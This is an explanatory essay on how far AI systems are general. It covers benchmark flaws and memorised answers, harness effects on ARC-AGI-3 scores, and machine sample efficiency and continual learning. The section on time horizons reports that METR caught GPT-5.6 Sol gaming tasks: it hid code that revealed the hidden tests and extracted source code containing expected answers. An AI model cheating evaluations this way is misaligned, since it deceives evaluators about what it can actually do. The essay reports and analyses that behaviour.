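Better evidence has come from general models that overtook specialised ones. In 2024 two DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal. A year later an experimental OpenAI language model, which the company described as a general reasoning model, scored 35, enough for gold. If language models were only collections of narrow skills, one would expect specialised systems to stay ahead.

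Industry leaders have made stronger claims on looser grounds. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI. R&D World reports that he expected AI to manage almost any intellectual task people do on a computer within a couple of years, while remaining "very jagged". Some months later, he said that AGI had effectively arrived. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was already claiming AGI by the time of Brockman's interview, but he meant an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

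Gary Marcus takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that the mind has parts that work in different ways, and that language models imitate only one of them, the prediction of sequences. In R&D World's account, his newer examples of failure include a picture with five hands when the user asked for three. Examples like this date quickly. He makes a better case with AlphaFold 3, the DeepMind system that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. It is highly specialised, and biologists use it every day.

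Naam (2026) takes a position somewhere between these in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, saying that narrow superintelligence is already here but that real research is harder than benchmarks imply. This description fits OpenAI's figures fairly well, although "narrow" is an odd word for a single model that can work on proofs, programs and expense claims.

One way to test whether a model has a general ability or many narrow skills is to give it a kind of task its developers could not prepare for. A general ability should carry over at least partly. ARC-AGI-3 came close to such a test at its launch, and the result favoured the sceptics. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 69% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, but it scored 0.50% on the new games. The scoring penalises wasted moves, so it is a harsher measure than a count of games won, but people could complete every game.

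Six months later GPT-6 Astra had passed 60%. OpenAI may have built a model that is better at exploring unfamiliar places in general, or it may have trained the model on many similar games. Outsiders can't tell which from the score. A fourth set of tasks that differed from the games as much as the games differed from the grids would help settle this, if someone tested the models on it before their developers had seen it.

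## Do test scores misstate how general the systems are?

Test scores sometimes overstate what the systems can do and sometimes understate it. Training on the answers raises a score, while unfair grading or an awkward testing setup can lower it. These errors can be larger than the difference between one generation of models and the next. Better tests would remove some of the error but probably not all of it. Computers can mark some kinds of work much more easily than others, and developers test and train models mainly on the easily marked kinds, so progress tends to look broader than it is.

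### Remembered answers and unfair tests

SWE-bench Verified, for about two years a standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as a real bug report or request that a programmer later dealt with. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The change must pass all of a set of tests that the model has not seen, which check that it does what it should and has not broken anything else. OpenAI compiled the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and dropping the unfair ones.

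By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. It audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

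In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail of the original fix that the report didn't mention. One set of tests, for example, required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that nobody had asked for. One report described a single mistake in a root-finding function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

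These faults lower scores by failing correct work. OpenAI also found a fault that raises them. The problems and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. To test what three models had memorized, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt them about every problem, varying its tactics over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem and its fix from the problem's ID alone.

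The two faults also interact. A model that has never seen the fix is unlikely to guess the name `get_annotation`, however well it programs, but one that remembers the fix can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the report did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that introduced it. On problems like these, the score may measure memory more than programming skill.

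The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. Vals AI, a testing company, put Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard in September 2026. If that covers all 500 problems, the model failed only 15 and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have done so without remembering the fixes, since a good programmer can sometimes guess what a project's tests will expect. But the rise from 81% to 97% can't be taken as a gain in programming skill alone. Epoch AI once described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

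Sceptics have used this in their arguments. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes that when SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommends, came out, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. The comparison exaggerates the effect of memorisation, because the designers of SWE-bench Pro also chose longer and harder problems. OpenAI did find fewer and milder signs of memorised answers on SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

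#### Work that passes but should not

Automatic tests can also pass work that a person would send back. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. The agents used models from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and didn't tell the maintainers which were which.

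The maintainers approved 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68 to allow for their strictness. Even then, approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, but others broke existing code or failed to solve the problem.

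METR also had maintainers review some changes that had *failed* the tests, and they found a valid one for only 1 problem in 27. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure of 59.4%. The difference may be partly because OpenAI audited only roughly the hardest quarter of the benchmark, and because a change that fails an unfair test can also be wrong.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with one harness and 99.9% with another. The harnesses, which ARC Prize describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, let it remember different amounts of the game so far.

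With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the harness condensed the record of the game when it grew too long. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
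|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With reasoning turned off, the harness should have had little reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain presumably came from how it handled the record of the game. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

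OpenAI had objected to ARC Prize's official harness two months before Astra came out. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded a model's reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing these two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that ARC Prize's average human tester scored 48% on those games.

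Both of Astra's scores depend on a harness as well as the model, because no model can play without one. The 62.7% score is the right one to compare with earlier models' scores, because it came from the same Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score still rose eightfold, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

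The 99.9% figure seems better for judging whether a system that people can use is able to learn unfamiliar games. The human players remembered their reasoning between moves, so a model that loses its reasoning after every move is at a disadvantage they didn't have. OpenAI also uses the two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming assistant, so they are not specific to these games.

That defence does not extend to every harness. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the benchmark but cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built. If engineers write a harness with particular games in mind, some of the ability is theirs. ARC Prize also tried Astra with a harness that let it write and run programs, and Astra built maze solvers and planners for each game. The human testers had no such tools, or even a scratch pad.

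ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set its human baseline at the median number of moves among those who completed each level. This baseline is fairly demanding because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. Astra, with the Provider Adapter, beat it on 96% of levels and used about half as many moves on average. But counting moves doesn't measure how much practice a system had before the test, which Chollet's definition of intelligence would include. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

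The same model showed much less progress on other tests. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, gave Astra 61 on its general index at launch, the same as the model it replaced. Astra was better at long office tasks but worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index with harder tasks, so these scores are out of date. Still, anyone who had seen only this index would have concluded that progress had stopped, even though ARC-AGI-3 suggested that it was rapid.

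### Three time horizons for one model

Even with the tasks and the harness settled, somebody has to decide what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task it would complete half the time, under three rules:

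| How METR counted cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The longest horizon is at least 24 times the shortest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. At METR's estimated rate of one doubling every 131 days, that is about 20 months of progress.

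None of these rules is satisfactory. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as success rewards the wrong skill, since finding a hole in a test may be difficult but isn't what the task was for. Ignoring those attempts leaves no results for several of the longest tasks, which is why the range is so wide.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from OpenAI's other results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best models of the time. If METR caught most of the cheating, 11.3 hours is probably a cautious estimate of what Sol could do without cheating. METR thinks the rate of cheating also depends on the prompts and the wording of the instructions, so different wording might have changed all three figures.

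### What reviews of benchmarks found

Weak benchmarks are common. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 specialists review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to (construct validity). Only 16% used error ranges or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites another review, for the European Commission's research centre, that lists nine systemic problems, including bad incentives and the risk of gaming.

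One of Bean's examples is the AIME, the mathematics exam on which o1 did well. Students take the exam without calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could score highly and still get the same kind of problem wrong when the numbers are awkward.

The grading of agent tests has had even less scrutiny. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) looked at five widely used setups, including ones based on SWE-bench and OSWorld, and found that nobody had assessed the validity of their grading in a form that could be used to convert a score into an estimate of ability. It concludes that an agent that scores 82% does not necessarily have 82% of the ability being tested.

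High scores for knowledge, reasoning and comprehension may not show that a model has three distinct abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 56 benchmarks and 53 models. If reasoning were a distinct ability, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. In some cases, tests with the same format gave more similar rankings than tests of the same supposed ability. One test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests.

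Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, including four "economic" ones that imitate paid professional work. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the economic ones did not form a separate factor. But when Zhu used linear methods to predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the others, three factors worked slightly better than one. This suggests that the scores reflect more than one ability, although not one that matches the "economic" label. The evidence is fragile, because the result reversed when he used methods based on decision trees.

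A long list of high scores is therefore weaker evidence of breadth than it looks, because many of the tests may be measuring similar things. But this doesn't show that the models have only one ability. The open models in Desai's sample ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and, as with the general factor, such a wide range can hide real differences between abilities. Comparing models of similar size would be more informative.

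### Easy to mark, easy to train

Even if researchers fixed all these faults, they would still have to choose which tasks to test, and they tend to choose ones that a computer can mark easily. In Bean's review, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on an exact match with a stored answer. Developers prefer the same tasks for training, because reinforcement learning needs a mark for every attempt. The tests therefore cover the tasks on which training works best, even if no developer trains on the test questions.

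A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Say that 30% of useful tasks are easy to mark, and that models start out succeeding at 40% of every kind. After two years of training, they succeed at 90% of the easily marked tasks and 50% of the rest. The benchmarks show a gain of 50 points, but the gain across all useful tasks is only

$$0.3 \times 50 + 0.7 \times 10 = 22 \text{ points}$$

The same bias may influence what researchers work on. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that models may still be unable to keep learning over long periods partly because nobody has a good benchmark for it.

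The seriousness of the bias depends mainly on how well skill carries over from tasks that are easy to mark to hard-to-mark ones. If it carries over well, the second figure in the example would be much closer to 90% than to 50%, and the benchmarks would be only slightly misleading. Some skill does carry over in language models, but I know of no measurement that settles how much.

METR's study of maintainers allows a rough check, because the automatic tests and the maintainers judged the same changes. The automatic scores were too high, but it isn't clear that the gap was growing. They rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' approval, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The check is also undemanding, since both methods judged small software fixes,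 which are fairly easy to mark.

Some tests have less of this bias. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, OpenAI had specialists write tasks in private and had trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive, which is presumably why there aren't more tests like it.

### Code written and software released

Another way to check the scores is to see what people produce with the systems. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up AI tools with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. For developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, output grew by these multiples:

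| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day, according to MIT Sloan, yet a 180% rise in commits went with only a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this by weak links. Software needs both code and human effort, such as reviewing the code and preparing a release, and extra code is little use without more of that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights, to keep the example simple, finished output $Y$ then depends on code $X$ and human effort $H$ as follows:

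$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If $X$ and $H$ both start at 1, so does $Y$. Raising $X$ to 2.8 raises $Y$ to 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise $Y$ only to 1.26 if people put in the same effort as before.

### Slow adoption or missing ability

These figures support a common defence of the test scores, that human review and slow adoption hold back output rather than any lack of ability. METR similarly does not treat its maintainers' low approval rates as a limit on what the models can do. It points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would revise the work after a first rejection, and that better prompting might have fixed many of the faults.

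This is a reasonable explanation of the release figures. A company that hired a perfect programmer would still need time to decide what to build and to get it to customers. But the explanation also implies that the systems' generality is quite limited. People review the code partly because some of it is wrong, and reviewing code and preparing a release are also intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. A system as general as the people it works with could take over much of that work too, though its owners might not let it at first.

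Data on the apps themselves are inconclusive. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. They can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet.

A more direct test would give agents a whole job and remove the human steps in between. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have memorised the answers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original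 authors rejected both results.

Slow adoption and queues for human review can't explain this, because people judged the work only after it was finished. But there were only two cases, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harder to please. The agents did well at the engineering and badly at the open-ended research, which is harder to check. One would expect this pattern if training on easily checked tasks had made the models look more general than they are.

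## Do machines learn as efficiently and as lastingly as people?

Machines need far more data than people to reach a given level of skill, and current language models do not get lastingly better at a job by doing it. Popular comparisons exaggerate the data gap by matching an untrained network against a person with years of experience. The failure to learn on the job is harder to explain away, and it may be one reason agents do well at the kinds of work their developers trained them for and much worse at other work.

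### Words and miles

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given number of examples or hours of practice. Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or less than 100 million by the age of 13, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. Language models read vastly more:

| Model | Training text (tokens) | Multiple of a child's 100 million words |
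|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | 2 trillion | 20,000 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 15 trillion | 150,000 |
| Qwen 3 (2025) | 36 trillion | 360,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 40 trillion | 400,000 |

The figures for the three newer models come from *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong that tries to explain away most of the gap. A token is usually a little shorter than a word, so the true multiples are somewhat lower.

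In LeCun's comparison, teenagers learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, which is 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its self-driving software switched on. The companies may not train on every mile, but Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel counts all 16 years of the teenager's life as training and still finds a gap of three or four orders of magnitude. Tesla's mileage is roughly consistent with his estimate. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, while driving Tesla's 10 billion miles at 30 miles an hour would take 330 million hours, about 3,600 times as long.

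These ratios measure how much input each learner receives, but not how much it learns. Some of the extra text gives the machine knowledge that no 13-year-old has, such as how to write legal contracts in twenty languages. A fair test of efficiency would give a machine and a child the same amount of language and compare what they learned.

### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest, comes close to this. In the first round, in 2023, Warstadt and colleagues limited entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller category. More than half of the text they supplied was speech, such as film subtitles and recorded conversations, and about 40% was suitable for children. Entrants submitted 162 models.

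To test grammar, the organisers showed each model pairs of nearly identical sentences and checked whether it gave the acceptable one a higher probability. They also tested the models on general language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. A third test checked which kind of rule a model prefers. For example, a model might learn to label "The big dog barked" as 1 and "A dog barked" as 0. The label could depend on the word "the" or on the adjective, so the model's label for "A big dog barked" shows which rule it learned.

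| Test | ELC-BERT, the winner (100 million words) | Llama 2 (2 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Grammar of dialogue and questions | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| General language tasks | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Preference for grammatical rules | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Overall | 0.74 | 0.71 |

ELC-BERT scored higher overall than Llama 2, which was trained on about 20,000 times as much text. Its whole lead comes from the test of which rules a model prefers, which counts for a fifth of the overall score. Without that test, Llama 2 would have come out slightly ahead. The small models also had an advantage on the general tasks, because they got extra training on each one while Llama 2 got only examples in its prompt. The grammar result looks sound, though, and the best small model scored only about 3% below people.

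A network can therefore learn a great deal of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. But ELC-BERT went through its text more than 450 times, so it processed some 45 billion words. People replay memories too, but Steven Byrnes, commenting on the LessWrong post, points out that someone replaying a memory isn't taking in anything new. He thinks such repetition is useful when data is scarce but somewhat irrelevant to a comparison with people.

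Later organisers agreed that repeating the training text hundreds of times was unlike childhood. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cap of 1 billion words in total, or ten passes through the larger collection. The organisers also hoped to test general language tasks with prompts alone, but found that 100 million words were too few for reliable in-context learning. Earlier research found that the mechanism behind in-context learning develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child can learn the rules of a new game from a short explanation, so the contest narrows the gap with children much more in grammar than in learning new tasks, and learning new tasks matters more for general intelligence.

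### Little text and unlimited computing

Text on the web grows by about 3% a year, much more slowly than training compute. Kim, Kotha and colleagues therefore asked how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute (*Pre-training under infinite compute*, 2025). They used 200 million tokens and models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

With standard methods, extra passes through the text or extra parameters eventually made the models worse at predicting new text, because they were memorising the training text. The researchers prevented this by strengthening weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so a parameter stays large only if the data keeps pushing it away from zero. The best setting was 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Averaging three models gave better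 results than the researchers projected for a single model of unlimited size.

They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination. That combination is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size, so nobody has trained it. But much of the benefit doesn't require a huge system. When they trained one small model to imitate eight, it kept 83% of the improvement from averaging.

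Other groups report savings of a similar size. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) claims that a set of models with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model does from a billion. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues that repeated text works almost as well as new text for up to four passes, after which the benefit fades quickly. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding or replacing some words and having the model predict text in a different order made hundreds of passes productive. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that training on a model's many rewrites of 200 million tokens of text helped even on top of averaging.

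According to the LessWrong post, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict patterns on a grid, each produced by a different hidden rule, before training it on any language. About 160 million tokens of these patterns prepared it better for language than ten times as many tokens of web text did.

These gains are large for a fairly new line of research, but a fivefold or tenfold improvement closes little of a 100,000-fold gap. All the experiments used tiny amounts of text by current standards, and Kim and colleagues only predict that their gains would persist with more text.

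Bigger models need less text to reach the same loss, and the brain has many more synapses than any model has parameters, so size might account for the rest. Patel used Hoffmann's formula for loss to argue that it can't. In a model that divides its computing in the best way, the terms for too few parameters and too little text are nearly equal. If the number of parameters becomes infinite, the first term disappears and the second can grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. The text can then shrink by a factor of

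$$1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

The saving would be larger for a small model trained on an unusually large amount of text, at about 55-fold for Llama-3 8B. Neither saving is close to the difference between a model and a child. However, Hoffmann fitted the formula to ordinary training runs, so it may not hold for a brain-sized network that makes much better use of its data.

### What a child starts with

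Evolution may count as earlier training for a child's brain, but the genome seems too small to hold what that training produced. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it can store at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

This rules out the idea that evolution passes on a trained network. Evolution's contribution could still be large, because a short set of instructions can spare a learner an enormous amount of experience. Genes could specify which parts of the brain connect, how synapses change, and what a child finds rewarding or surprising. Patel similarly suggests that evolution is like the engineer who chooses a network's settings and loss function, rather than like the training run.

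People also rely heavily on prior knowledge when they learn something new. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that its objects no longer looked like ladders, keys or monsters. With the main visual clues hidden, people took more than 20 minutes to finish the game instead of less than two. Most of the changes barely affected a reinforcement-learning program's performance, because it had started without any knowledge of what a ladder is for. The experiment doesn't separate what evolution supplied from what the players had learned in childhood.

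By the same reasoning, a teenager learning to drive is adapting nearly two decades of experience. Byrnes accepts this but still doubts that current methods are as good as the brain's. If they were, he argues, a company could let a general learning program spend the equivalent of 18 years learning from virtual worlds, books and videos, then teach it to drive in 30 hours. That would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done, so he infers that no such program exists. The post's author agrees that some ideas are missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Tesla's current car computer has only 16 gigabytes of memory, which limits the size of the network it can run, and smaller networks need more data.

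Byrnes seems right about the present. The 60% is a guess about an experiment nobody has run, and the author concedes that current methods can't yet learn to drive the way a person does.

### Counting what the senses deliver

Children also see, hear and touch things while they learn to talk. Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes had delivered more than 50 times as much data as the text used to train a language model. The LessWrong post revises this with a lower, measured rate for the optic nerve. With a million fibres per eye at 10 bits a second, an allowance of 20% for what the second eye adds, and 200 million waking seconds by the age of 12, the total is

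$$10^6 \times 10 \times 1.2 \times (2 \times 10^8) = 2.4 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

Forty trillion tokens, at roughly 4 bits each, carry about $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ bits, so by this count the child still receives 15 times as much data.

Byrnes objects that most of the brain's sensory data can't be necessary for intelligence, because sight supplies more than 99% of it and people born blind are about as intelligent as anyone else. Patel adds that deaf people who use sign language and writing take in far fewer than 200 million words while growing up, with no loss of general intelligence.

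The objection defeats the argument based on counting bits, but leaves room for a better version. A blind child still handles objects, moves around, and finds out at once what each action does. Text can't provide that experience, and a little of it may teach more than a lot of looking. Current networks would still need a way to use it. In the 2024 BabyLM contest, no entry that learned from pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline models, so adding sensory data is not enough with the methods people have tried.

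### Fast learning that doesn't last

Trained language models can learn from very few examples within a single session. A leading model can use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its documentation once, and it picks up a project's conventions as it works. The gap in learning efficiency between an experienced person and a trained model is much smaller than the ratio of words they have learned from suggests.

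In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel explains why this skill is hard to extend. For each token in its prompt, Llama 3 70B stores 320 kilobytes in a temporary memory. Its parameters take up $70 \times 10^9 \times 16$ bits, or 0.075 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. The temporary memory therefore holds about 35 million times as much per token. Storage isn't the same as learning, but this gap may help explain why a model can use a page in its prompt so much better than a page that appeared once in its training data.

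A million-token prompt would take up 320 gigabytes, more than the memory of one Nvidia B200. Patel estimates that an hour of video uses about a million tokens, so six months of work experience would not fit. Researchers have found ways to compress this data, but it normally disappears when the session ends.

### Why new training erases old skills

Continual learning means learning lastingly from new experience after the original training, without losing earlier skills. The obvious method, to keep training the model on new data as it arrives, has a problem that appears even in a network with two parameters, whose output is $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$.

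In task A, the input $(1, 1)$ should give 2. Starting from zero, training raises both weights equally until $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1$, which gives the correct output. In task B, the input $(1, 0)$ should give 3. Because $x_2$ is zero, $w_2$ has no effect on the output, so training doesn't change it and raises only $w_1$, to 3. The network now gets task B right, but on task A it gives $3 + 1 = 4$ instead of 2.

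The network could have done both tasks with the weights $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$, but it lost the old skill because training on task B's examples did not lower $w_2$. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after a network that had learned to add one to a number lost that skill while learning to add two.

#### Replay

Replay mixes examples of old tasks into the new training. If training alternates between tasks A and B, the two weights settle at 3 and −1. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, calls replay simple, widely used and often effective for language models. One team it cites made a Japanese model by continuing to train Llama 2 on a mixture of Japanese and English.

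The developer has to keep the old data and use computing power to train on it again with every update. If the old data is missing, the model can generate substitutes, an approach that *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) calls self-generated replay.

#### Protected weights

Another approach makes it costly to change the parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. In the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, training on task B minimises

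$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on task B, $w_i^*$ is the value of a parameter after task A, $F_i$ measures how much task A depended on it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. In the example, task A depended equally on both weights. With $F_i = \lambda = 1$ and a loss of half the squared error, training stops at $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$. The network then gives 3 on task A instead of 2, and 2 on task B instead of 3.

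The penalty halves the forgetting but also prevents the network from fully learning the new task. It misses the solution to both tasks because it protects each weight separately, while task A depends only on their sum. A penalty that covered every pair of weights would find the solution, but it would require a table with about $10^{24}$ entries for a model with a trillion parameters.

Developers can also freeze the original parameters and train a small added set, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes. Removing the added set restores the original model exactly. But while the added set is in use, it can change the model's answers to old questions, and its small size limits how much new information it can store.

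#### Test-time training and external memory

In test-time training, a model adjusts some of its parameters on its input while it works. Tandon and colleagues (2025) prepared a model in advance so that these adjustments had an effect similar to in-context learning. If a developer discards the changes afterwards, the model doesn't forget what it knew before, but it also learns nothing lasting.

With external memory, a program writes notes or saves documents and looks them up later, without changing its parameters, so new information doesn't overwrite old skills. This works well for facts such as where a company keeps its files. Patel doubts that notes can pass on skills. He compares this approach to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try it once and write advice for the next beginner.

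### Recent results, and learning from use

Some of the strongest results of 2025 came from changing very few parameters. Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a fairly small language model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that a new fact used much more than ordinary text did. After the model learned new facts, its score on an older question-answering test fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when they updated the whole model in the usual way, and by 71% when they updated only a small set of added parameters. That is a big improvement, but the test involved isolated facts, which are much easier to separate than the skills of a job.

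In another 2025 experiment, SEAL, researchers at MIT had a model write its own training material about a passage and then trained the model on that material. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without access to the text, up from about 33%. As it trained on more passages, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually fell.

In 2026 researchers took a lot of interest in on-policy self-distillation. After a model has spent a long session learning how an office works, for example, the developer trains the original model, without the record of that session, to make the same predictions as the model that has the record. The session needs no outside score, and the training gives feedback on every token instead of a single score at the end. Patel thinks this could preserve what matters from a session without overwriting much else. He gives no measurements, however, and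 the method can only pass on what the model learned during the session.

A few products learn lastingly from use. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers as they type, updates its model based on which suggestions they accept, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Systems that choose advertisements have worked similarly for years. But all of Cursor Tab's users teach it the same narrow task. Patel has not seen a product learn different things for different users in this way, because one user's sessions don't provide enough data. Sample efficiency and continual learning are therefore closely connected, since anyone learning a particular job has only that job's experience to learn from.

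### Building in skills one by one

Patel sees evidence of this weakness in how AI companies spend their money. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use before starting work. He argues that building these environments is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that general intelligence isn't close if they won't.

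Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a network to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks of its own. Employers value human workers partly because nobody has to build a training program for each task.

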